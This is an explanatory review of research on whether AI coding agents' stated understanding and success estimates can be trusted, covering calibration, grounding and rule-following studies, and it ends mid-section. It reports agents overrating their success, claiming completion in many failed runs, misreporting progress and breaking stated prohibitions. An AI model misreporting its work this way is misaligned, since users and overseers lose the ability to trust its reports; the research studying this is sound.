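# Can AI agents be trusted when they say they understand a delegated task?

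## What is an agent claiming when it says it understands a task?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by editing files, running commands or operating a web browser. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies it with context, runs the tools it calls for, and controls whether it can ask the user questions. Many people now delegate to agents, meaning they hand over a whole task in a sentence or two and come back later for the result. The agent usually begins straight away, sometimes after saying "I understand". Researchers can measure whether that statement gives the user any reason to expect the right result. Most of them have measured this on coding agents, so their findings may not apply to other tasks, such as booking travel or drafting contracts.

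Suppose a developer tells an agent to "add pagination to the results page". Pagination means breaking up a long list so that it doesn't load all at once. The developer may picture numbered pages linked at the bottom, or infinite scroll, where more results appear as the visitor moves down. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, describes a case in which an agent took pagination to mean infinite scroll when the developer wanted page navigation. The request allowed both readings, and the agent chose a sensible one.

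The intended task is what the developer wants done, including anything the request leaves out. A request is underspecified if it doesn't determine the intended task.

### Three claims in one sentence

An agent that answers "I understand" to the pagination request is claiming, roughly, that it knows what the user wants, has the information it needs, and can do the task. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

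- **Intent.** The agent has read the whole project, knows where the results come from, and writes flawless infinite scroll. The developer wanted numbered pages.
- **Information.** The agent correctly settles on numbered pages and knows how to build them. But a row of page links requires the total number of results, which comes from a separate service, and neither the request nor the project files give that service's address.
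- **Ability.** The agent knows that the developer wants numbered pages and has every address and file. Its code still loses the visitor's search filters between page 1 and page 2, and it can't work out why.

Intent is worth separating from other information, even though the developer's wish is also a fact the agent lacks, because an agent is less likely to notice that it has misread intent. An agent without the service's address will sooner or later reach a step it can't complete. But if it wrongly takes "pagination" to mean infinite scroll, it may never notice a problem, because infinite scroll works.

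Tang and colleagues sorted failures in real sessions into seven main kinds, three of which roughly correspond to the claims above: acting on a wrong interpretation of the request, misdiagnosing the project (most often because the agent acted before it had looked at enough of it), and attempting the right task with faulty code. They treated breaking a constraint the developer had stated and misreporting progress as two separate kinds. The match is loose because their categories describe breakdowns that developers pushed back on, not what an agent "believed" at the start.

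The claims also differ in who can check them. Tests can catch the lost search filters, and anyone who looks through the project can see that the address is missing. But only the developer can say which kind of pagination they had in mind. If the agent writes its own tests for infinite scroll, those tests will pass even if the developer wanted the other design. A good result doesn't prove much about whether the agent understood the developer's intent, because an agent that picks between the two designs at random will please half of its users.

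### The forms a claim takes

An agent makes a comprehension claim whenever it conveys that it understands a task, even if it doesn't use the word "understand". The four main forms are saying so, restating the task, giving a success estimate (a probability that it will complete the task or has completed it), and starting work without asking a question.

These carry different amounts of content. "Got it" covers intent, information and ability but commits the agent to nothing in particular. A restatement is mostly about intent, and its value depends on how much it adds to the original wording. A success estimate covers ability, and it also covers intent and information if "success" means doing the intended task. But an agent that gives 80% may only mean that the infinite scroll will probably work.

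An agent that starts a task without comment is implicitly claiming to understand it, and this form of the claim is the easiest to overlook. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), a study of everyday conversation, explains why starting counts as a claim. A person who answers a question straight away has passed up the chance to ask for a repeat or an explanation, and so implies that they understood. The answer also shows part of what they understood. Someone who replies "about a hundred miles" has evidently heard a question about distance, and if the question was about something else, the asker can object at once.

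An agent that goes straight to work passes up the same chance, and the user may not see how it interpreted the task until much later. A developer watching the first lines of code might notice that the agent chose infinite scroll, but one who has gone to lunch won't find out until the feature is finished. The agent has made a silent assumption, meaning that it chose between readings of the task without telling the user.

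Whether an agent asks questions also depends partly on its harness, the software around the model. If the harness gives the agent no way to ask, its silence is very weak evidence that it understands the task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of five models with four harnesses on the same tasks, and found that the rate of clarification requests varied more between harnesses than between models. So a user who takes silence as a sign of the model's confidence may be seeing an effect of the harness.

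### What a request can leave open

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings. It has missing information when the task needs a requirement or fact that the request doesn't contain. The two can be hard to tell apart. An unstated page size, for example, could be a missing number or an ambiguity between 10, 20 and 50. As a rule of thumb, the problem is ambiguity if the request contains a phrase with several plausible meanings, and missing information if it contains nothing on that point to interpret.

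Huang and colleagues combine this distinction with a division of the task into goal, context and constraints. They wrote complete versions of 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and then made six variants per task, each mainly targeting one kind of gap. For example, in a task about counting lines in a file, the ambiguous-goal variant replaces the request for an exact count with a request for a suitable summary. The table below applies their scheme to the pagination request.

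| Part of the task | What it covers | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The final state, the deliverables, and what counts as complete | "Add pagination" could mean numbered pages or infinite scroll | "Work on the results page", with no outcome given |
| Context | The items, inputs, environment and operational facts that the work needs | "The results page", on a site with separate pages for product results and order results | The address of the service that supplies the result count |
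| Constraints | Permitted actions, access and approval rules, and things to preserve | "Leave the search code alone", when both the page and the server contain search code | The rule that database changes need approval |

Information missing from the request may be in a project file, a tool description or an error message. An agent that finds it there doesn't need to ask the user.

Missing constraints seem the hardest gap to notice, because the request reads as complete without them. Nothing in "add pagination to the results page" suggests that the database has an approval rule, so an agent can finish the job and break the rule in the same run. Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance separately and count a success only when both pass, even if the agent never saw the constraint. That seems right as a measure of what the user ends up with, but it is a harsh measure of the agent's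 fault, since the agent fails for breaking rules that nobody gave it.

### Scoring a success estimate

The success estimate is the easiest of the four forms of comprehension claim to score, because it is a number. For example, if an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks and succeeds at four, it has overestimated its success rate by 40 percentage points.

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match its actual success rates. Of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success, about 80% should succeed. Here 40% did, so the agent is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

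The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each of the four successes contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the six failures contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.16 + 3.84 = 4.00, and dividing by ten gives 0.40. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. An agent with no idea whether it would succeed could answer 50% for every task and score 0.25, which is better than this agent's score.

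Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and all of them are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

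Calibration and discrimination can come apart, as two other imaginary agents with the same four successes and six failures show:

| Estimates | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% on every task | 0 points | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the four successes, 70% on the six failures | 38 points | 0.30 | 1.0 |

The agent that always answers 40% is perfectly calibrated over these ten tasks, but its estimates don't help the user decide which results to inspect. The agent that answers 90% or 70% is badly overconfident, yet a user who learned to check the results it rated 70% would catch every failure. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration when the user is choosing which finished tasks to review. To decide whether to delegate a task at all, the user needs the probability itself to be about right, and real agents tend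 to put it too high.

All these numbers also depend on what the evaluator counts as success. If success means passing automated tests, and infinite scroll passes them, an agent can look well calibrated while regularly building the wrong thing.

### How people check understanding

People have the same problem with each other and have developed routines for handling it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), the standard account, describes grounding as the process by which speaker and listener reach a shared belief that the listener has understood, "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is higher when more is at stake, so a change to a live shop needs more checking than a throwaway prototype of the results page.

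Clark and Brennan also distinguish hearing the words correctly from understanding what the speaker meant. In their example, a Marx Brothers joke, Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico, who heard every word, asks where he should meet him. People look for positive evidence that they've been understood, such as a nod, a fitting reply or a repetition, rather than assuming it until someone complains.

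Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, starting the relevant next step, an acknowledgment such as "uh huh", a demonstration of what the listener has understood, and a word-for-word repeat. Repeats are most useful for phone numbers, names and addresses, where the main danger is mishearing. Clark and Schaefer say that a verbatim repeat shows what the listener heard, while a paraphrase shows what the listener understood. A typed request normally reaches an agent intact, so an agent that repeats it word for word gives little evidence that it understood.

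Pilots repeat instructions back to air traffic controllers, who listen for mistakes. This procedure, called a readback, works well against mishearing. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape and found errors in fewer than 1% of full readbacks. Controllers missed three of the 27 readback errors on the tapes.

A correct readback doesn't guarantee the right action. The FAA's *Line Up and Wait* (2025), a bulletin article from the US aviation regulator, covers 100 events in 2022 and 2023 in which controllers told an aircraft to wait on the runway and the pilot took off, or tried to, without clearance. The readback was correct in 77% of them. (This is a share of failures, and it doesn't show how often a correct readback is followed by one, which is presumably very rare.) DiFiore and Cardosi (2006), in *Human Factors in Airport Surface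 Incidents*, studied pilots who made a different runway error, crossing the line where they should have stopped short of a runway. More than 40% of them reported that they had meant to stop and crossed without realizing it. In terms of the three claims, these pilots knew what the controller wanted but failed to do it.

Medicine has a routine for checking understanding that asks for more than repetition. *Tool: Teach-Back*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes asking patients to explain in their own words what they need to know or do. Patients who are asked "Do you understand?" often say yes when they may not, because they wrongly think they do or are embarrassed. If a patient's explanation is wrong, the clinician explains again in a different way and repeats the check. AHRQ also suggests having patients show what they will do, for example with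 the actual pills in front of them.

Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, measured the effect of teach-back on 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department. After a standard discharge, 49.0% had incomplete comprehension of at least one topic, such as their treatment or the symptoms that should bring them back. With teach-back, 11.9% did. Teach-back added 1 minute 39 seconds on average. The immediate gap probably overstates the benefit, since these patients had just rehearsed the same topics with a nurse who corrected them. Two to four days later, the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%. The study wasn't randomized. One group of patients came after the other, and everyone knew that a researcher was listening.

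Explaining a task is better evidence of understanding than repeating it, because an agent that had misunderstood would be less likely to give the same response. An agent planning infinite scroll would also write "You want me to add pagination to the results page." It would be unlikely to write "I'll show 20 results per page with numbered links underneath," and the developer can correct that plan in seconds if it's wrong. Applying the instruction to a new case is a stronger test because the answer isn't in the original wording. For example, the developer could ask what a visitor should see after reloading page 3, which doesn't exist in an infinite-scroll design. But language models produce fluent explanations easily, so a good one may be weaker evidence from an agent than from a patient.

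## Do agents' success estimates predict whether they succeed?

Coding agents usually overestimate their chance of success, often by a wide margin. In some experiments, their estimates rank tasks in the right order barely better than chance, but in others the ranking is good enough for deciding which results to redo.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates from all three stages. The study used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from the history of real software projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and a copy of the code, and hidden tests check whether its patch (its change to the code) works. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the tasks.

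The estimates came from a separate agent running on the same model as the agent that did the work. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the task and search the code, but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it saw the first agent's steps so far. Afterwards it saw the finished patch, again with read-only access. One version of the prompt for this last stage included an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

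| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All nine average estimates are too high. Every model had a worse Brier score at each of these stages than an agent that always answers 50%. Claude with the bug-finding prompt came closest, scoring 0.26 against 0.25. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

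Asking all three models instead of one wouldn't have helped much. Before starting work, the models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary estimates made after it, even though the later estimates were based on more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the agent and distracts it from how hard the task is. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that it might not know the exact name the browser engine expected. After reading a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

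That explanation may be right, but the difference may also be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals were just as wide. With 100 tasks and 22 to 35 successes per model, none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

### Losing confidence midway

A user who learns partway through that a task is going badly can stop the agent or step in. Kaddour and colleagues collected agents' estimates of success at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 63% to 47%. Claude actually succeeded on 27% of tasks, so it was underconfident by the last point.

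But confidence fell about as much on tasks where the agent went on to succeed. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38). So a user who stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped would also have stopped it on tasks where it was going to succeed. Gemini may be a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but with only 22 successes that could easily be luck.

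### Looking for bugs, or just rescaling

Reviewers given the bug-finding prompt made lower estimates and sometimes found real problems. In one task, the agent had to make a library catalogue return a new identifier, and its patch failed. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer with the bug-finding prompt traced the code further, saw that a later step would drop the identifier, and estimated 25%.

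However, the prompt could lower an agent's average estimate either by helping it recognise bad patches or by making it less confident about every patch. To distinguish these effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on failures and on successes. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, which suggests that the prompt helped them tell bad patches from good ones, although neither difference was statistically significant. GPT's fell by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so the prompt had just made it less confident overall.

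For GPT, the same correction is available without a prompt. Platt scaling takes past estimates and their outcomes, and fits a curve of the form

new estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b)),

where s is the agent's original estimate and a and b are the two numbers that the fitting adjusts. If tasks that get 73% succeed about 35% of the time, the curve turns 73% into roughly 35%.

Kaddour and colleagues measured the result by expected calibration error, which sorts estimates into bands and averages the gap between the estimates and the success rate in each band. GPT's error was 0.42 with the ordinary prompt, 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt, and 0.01 after Platt scaling. The bug-finding prompt costs more, at $0.52 per task against $0.23. Platt scaling requires a record of outcomes on similar tasks, because a curve fitted to hard tasks would make the estimates too pessimistic on easy ones.

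As long as the curve rises, rescaling keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. GPT's original estimates barely separated successes from failures, so calibrating them well means moving most of them close to 35%.

### Why a calibrated estimate may not help with delegation

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks and an agent would succeed at 35 of them. Each success saves the developer 60 minutes, and each failure takes 40 minutes to check and undo. Delegating a task with success probability p saves 60p − 40(1 − p) minutes on average, so it's worth doing when p is above 40%.

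An agent that gives 35% for every task is perfectly calibrated here, and the developer should delegate nothing. Another agent with the same 35 successes might give 80% to 30 tasks and 16% to the other 70. If it succeeds at 24 of the first group and 11 of the second, it is also calibrated to the nearest percentage point. The developer can then delegate the first 30 tasks and save 24 × 60 − 6 × 40 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours.

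The developer can still learn from the first agent's estimate that handing over all the tasks would be a mistake. But they can't use it to choose which tasks to hand over, which is usually what someone with many tasks wants to know.

### Do agents act on their own estimates?

An agent's stated probability of success might have no connection to what it does. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* as part of three experiments.

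The first experiment measured only the estimates. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, after a warning that failure would be "a very costly mistake". Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and more capable models weren't generally better at making this distinction, although within the Claude family both this ability and calibration seemed to be improving. Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment because a model could otherwise solve a short problem before giving its estimate.

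In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences in which a model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one Python problem, with notional money at stake. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model saw the result before the next offer. The problems were chosen so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that could perfectly predict its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

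Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its ranking of the contracts was better than chance from the start and didn't improve, but Sonnet only benefited from the ranking once it began declining the contracts it rated lowest. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and earned roughly nothing. By the ninth contract, every model still predicted success more than half the time, despite a run of failures in its context.

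The models' decisions made sense given their predictions. A contract with success probability p is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. A model that estimates its chance of success at 80% therefore expects to gain 60 cents and accepts. If its real chance is 40%, it loses 20 cents on average because its estimate was too high.

Barkan and colleagues checked this more formally. Let u(w) be the value a model places on having w dollars. At the estimate p where it is indifferent between accepting and declining,

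p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

If every dollar is worth the same to the model, p comes out at 50%. For all the models p was higher than that, so they were averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues solved the equation for each model and found that u always rose with wealth, as it should for a rational decision maker. But any p strictly between 0 and 1 gives a rising u, so this part of the test is hard to fail. It is more informative that the models kept closely to a cut-off, accepting contracts when they rated their chance of success above it and declining them when they rated it below. So an agent that takes on a task it can't do has more likely misjudged its chances than ignored them.

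### Do estimates improve with experience of the task?

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 tasks of the same kind as SWE-bench Pro. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models gave an estimate after every tool call and another after submitting their work. The estimates mostly didn't get better as the models learned more about each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better at the end than at the first step. Models with hidden reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

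The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly at first on tasks they would solve, which made them better at ranking those tasks above the ones they would fail. Their ranking then got worse as their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they would fail, too.

Later work found more encouraging results for estimates made at the end of a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models with publicly available weights answer hard research questions by searching the web, and asked for a confidence score at every step. The scores' average AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the final step. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to how often the agents changed direction, since confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops has little to do with the final answer. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one clear switch to a new line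 of search.

These final scores were useful even though they were still about 34 points too high on average. Li and colleagues treated any final score below 90% as a predicted failure. Of the runs flagged this way, 88% failed, compared with about 62% of all runs, and they accounted for 76% of all failures. Restarting the flagged runs also gave more correct answers than interrupting agents midway to make them reflect, and took a similar number of steps.

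In a smaller test on coding, the scores became informative earlier. For three models working on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, AUROCs were already between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the final step. Li and colleagues suggest that the scores were informative earlier because commands change files and settings permanently, so agents switch direction less often than they do when searching the web. Kaddour and colleagues found much lower AUROCs, 0.51 to 0.58, for estimates made after the work was finished. The difference may partly be because Li and colleagues asked the working agent, which had seen every error message, while Kaddour and colleagues used a fresh reviewer that could only read.

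An agent's AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that an ordinary AUROC compares successes and failures from different tasks, so an agent can score well just by recognising which tasks are easy. To remove that effect, the paper also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. Recognising easy tasks is the skill a user needs when deciding what to delegate, but it's less help in judging whether one finished patch worked.

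Most agents finish by saying the work is done, without giving a numerical estimate of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claimed success in runs that had failed. On customer-service tasks, they did so in 45–48% of failures in most settings but only 3% in a telecom setting. Coding agents that operated everyday apps claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they explicitly reported a status. Other language models detected these false claims poorly, with AUROCs of at most 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, partly because the agents' confident closing language misled them.

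### Newer models

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are about a year old, and agents have become much more capable since. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Higher pass rates should shrink overconfidence even if agents get no better at predicting their own success. For example, if an agent always estimates a 77% chance of success, its estimate is 55 points too high when it succeeds 22% of the time and 3 points too low when it succeeds 80% of the time.

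Results on models from 2026 are mixed and come from different kinds of tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from scratch and then guessed their own scores on hidden tests, from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their guesses had little to do with how well they did on each task. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes guessing in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50.

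Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it predicted 86 for runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. But the study was small and preliminary, and Opus 5 averaged 96.8 on these tasks, which left it little room to guess too high. On one task where both newer models scored only 7 and 14.5, both guessed around 70.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before attempting two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading model with public weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the other. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by between 22 and 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

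Some leading models are also much better than others at showing which of their answers need checking. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers agents that answer questions from evidence. In its "clean" condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or higher, and 83% of them were correct. Claude Fable 5 put 97 answers in that range, and 95% were correct. It put another 20 in the 80s, and 65% of those were correct. Fable 5 was overconfident about those 20 answers, but its user would know to check them first. The confidence bands don't help a user of GPT-5.6 Sol in this way, because all its answers were in the top band.

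Robots and other physical agents show a similar spread. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models judge their own progress on physical tasks and found them generally overconfident. Their confidence separated correct judgments from incorrect ones with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.93, depending on the model and the stage of the work. So overconfidence is still common in 2026, but we can no longer assume that every model is overconfident or that an agent's estimates are useless for ranking.

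### Are people any better?

Chatbots probably don't differ much from people in how well they judge their own success, at least on short questions. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on tasks such as trivia and found that their confidence was about equally accurate and that both tended to be overconfident.

After doing the task, people were better than chatbots at correcting their estimates of how well they had done. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* gives the example of someone who expects 18 correct answers, gets 15, and will then typically guess about 16. The chatbots, if anything, tended to become more overconfident. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the confidence of three chatbots varied less with difficulty than people's does, and note that people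 underrate themselves on easy tasks and overrate themselves on hard ones.

These comparisons used older chatbots and questions that take about a minute to answer. A more relevant comparison would have programmers predict their own success on the tasks that agents get. Barkan and colleagues didn't attempt this because of the cost. Until someone does, the evidence can't show that a coding agent's estimates are worse than a human contractor's.

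### From success to understanding

These experiments are only weak evidence that agents which overrate their success also overrate their understanding, because a success estimate depends on both understanding and ability. The Python problems that Barkan and colleagues used came with complete, self-contained instructions, so there was little to misread, and the models were overconfident anyway. At least some of the overconfidence must therefore be about ability.

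An experiment can test whether an agent notices obstacles separately from how skilled it is. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) asks agents for the probability that completing the task is warranted at all, and scores the answer against whether the task was feasible or blocked. One of its tests pairs 32 blocked retail tasks with 32 feasible versions of them. An agent that gives both versions the same probability has missed the obstacle, however skilled it is. An ordinary success estimate on a single task can't show whether the agent noticed the obstacle.

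Another problem is that some hidden tests check for behavior that the request doesn't specify. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the request is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the hidden test requires the code to return the exact text "0-0-0". An agent could understand the request perfectly, stop the crash in another sensible way, and still fail.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for such tests and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. When they loosened the flagged tests on Verified and regraded 2,186 failed patches, 61% passed. OpenAI also audited Verified problems that models often failed, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI estimates that about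 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, including tasks with tests that are too lenient as well as too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version, keeps 642 of the 731 tasks.

Bad tests probably don't fully explain the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found. Suppose that 30 of their 100 tasks had bad tests, and that every model failed all 30 with patches that were actually correct. The true success rates would then be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the average estimates after the work of 73%, 77% and 61%. The gap for Claude nearly disappears, but this correction is deliberately generous. The AUROCs could also rise or fall, because some of the "failures" that the agents rated highly may have been correct patches.

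It's also debatable whether an agent deserves blame for failing a test of something it was never told. Nobody could have guessed "0-0-0", but an agent that noticed the request didn't say what to return could have lowered its estimate. An agent that still gives 90% has either missed the gap or assumed that its own choice would be acceptable, and the estimate alone isn't enough to tell which.

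## Can an agent describe a task correctly and still do it wrongly?

Yes, it can, although a correct description is a good sign. In the most direct test so far, coding agents met about 90% of the requirements they explained correctly and far fewer of those they explained wrongly. But the three best agents had correctly explained at least half of the requirements they failed to meet. Models also sometimes follow a rule that they can't state.

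### Starting on the right task and drifting

A model can do a task badly because it misunderstood the task, or because it understood but couldn't do it. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) presents a way to distinguish these causes on the n-back task, a standard memory test. The test shows letters one at a time, and the test-taker says whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 did badly on 2-back and 3-back, and concluded that the model's working memory holds about three items, much like a person's.

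Hu and Lewis made the models name the two letters they were comparing. If the letters are K, A, K, the right answer at the third letter on the 2-back task is "K and K are identical". A model that answers "K and A are different" has looked one step back instead of two. Weak memory would produce scattered mistakes, but a long run of correct 1-back answers means the model is doing the wrong task.

The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter on only 9% of 2-back steps, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 99%. Nearly all of Qwen's answers fitted 1-back, and even when corrected after each of ten practice attempts, it never got two in a row right. Gemma 2 27B, a mid-ranking model, started with 2-back but had mostly switched to 1-back about halfway through the 24 letters. When Hu and Lewis planted 1-back errors in its earlier answers, it kept to 1-back more often afterwards.

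These models are old, and the task is far simpler than the ones people delegate to agents. But Gemma's case shows why correct early answers are weak evidence about later ones. Someone who checked its first few answers would have concluded, correctly, that it was doing the right task at that point.

Newer models can stop following a rule that they can still restate. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, set up conversations that began with a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continued with questions that made the rule harder to follow. Whenever a model failed, they asked it to restate the rule in a copy of the conversation. Seven models failed 79 of 875 checks and restated the rule correctly after 70 of those failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. The other six models failed but restated the rule correctly in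 3.6% of their checks. That rate may be slightly too high, because answers that followed the rule but mishandled the new question also counted as failures.

Some of these failures look like limits of ability. In 50-turn conversations, the six models other than Gemini recalled every numerical rule but followed only 79% of them, and all five failures involved counting something in the model's own answer. Repeating the rule before each new question recovered 62% of the lost compliance, so reminders help even when the model hasn't forgotten it.

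An agent's compliance also depends on the type of rule. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared prohibitions, such as never revealing a password, with required actions. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with required actions stayed at 100%. A user who sees the agent completing every required action therefore gets no warning that it is breaking prohibitions more often. Both experiments were artificial, but agents break stated rules in real coding sessions too.

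### Defining a concept and using it

A model can explain a concept correctly and then immediately fail to apply it. In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled the gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haikus, so a teacher can learn a lot from one question. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept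 wrong elsewhere. If models can do that, passing a test designed for people doesn't show that a model understands the concept.

To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the same concepts in three ways:

- **Classifying.** The model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept. After a correct definition, the error rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or about 28% wrong answers.
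- **Generating.** It had to write an example that met given conditions, and failed 40% of the time.
- **Editing.** It had to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, and again failed 40% of the time.

In a separate test, models judged examples they had written. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier output about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. GPT-4o's rate suggests that its idea of the concepts was inconsistent, not just mistaken.

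The failures in the main test may not all show a lack of understanding. A person can know exactly what a Shakespearean sonnet is and still be unable to write one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but testing people on the same tasks would have been more convincing.

The models are also from 2024 and early 2025. More recent work suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) studied a game in which sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases and almost never carried one out, while the newer GPT-5-mini carried out correct strategies in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the prompt. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on Korean questions that required the same knowledge but increasingly demanding uses of it. Even when the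 prompt supplied the knowledge, accuracy on the most demanding questions ranged from 63% to 94%.

### Explaining a requirement and building it

None of these experiments shows whether a user should trust an agent that explains a delegated task well. To find out, researchers need to grade the agent's explanation against what the user really wants, then check whether the finished work meets that need. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000 in total payments.

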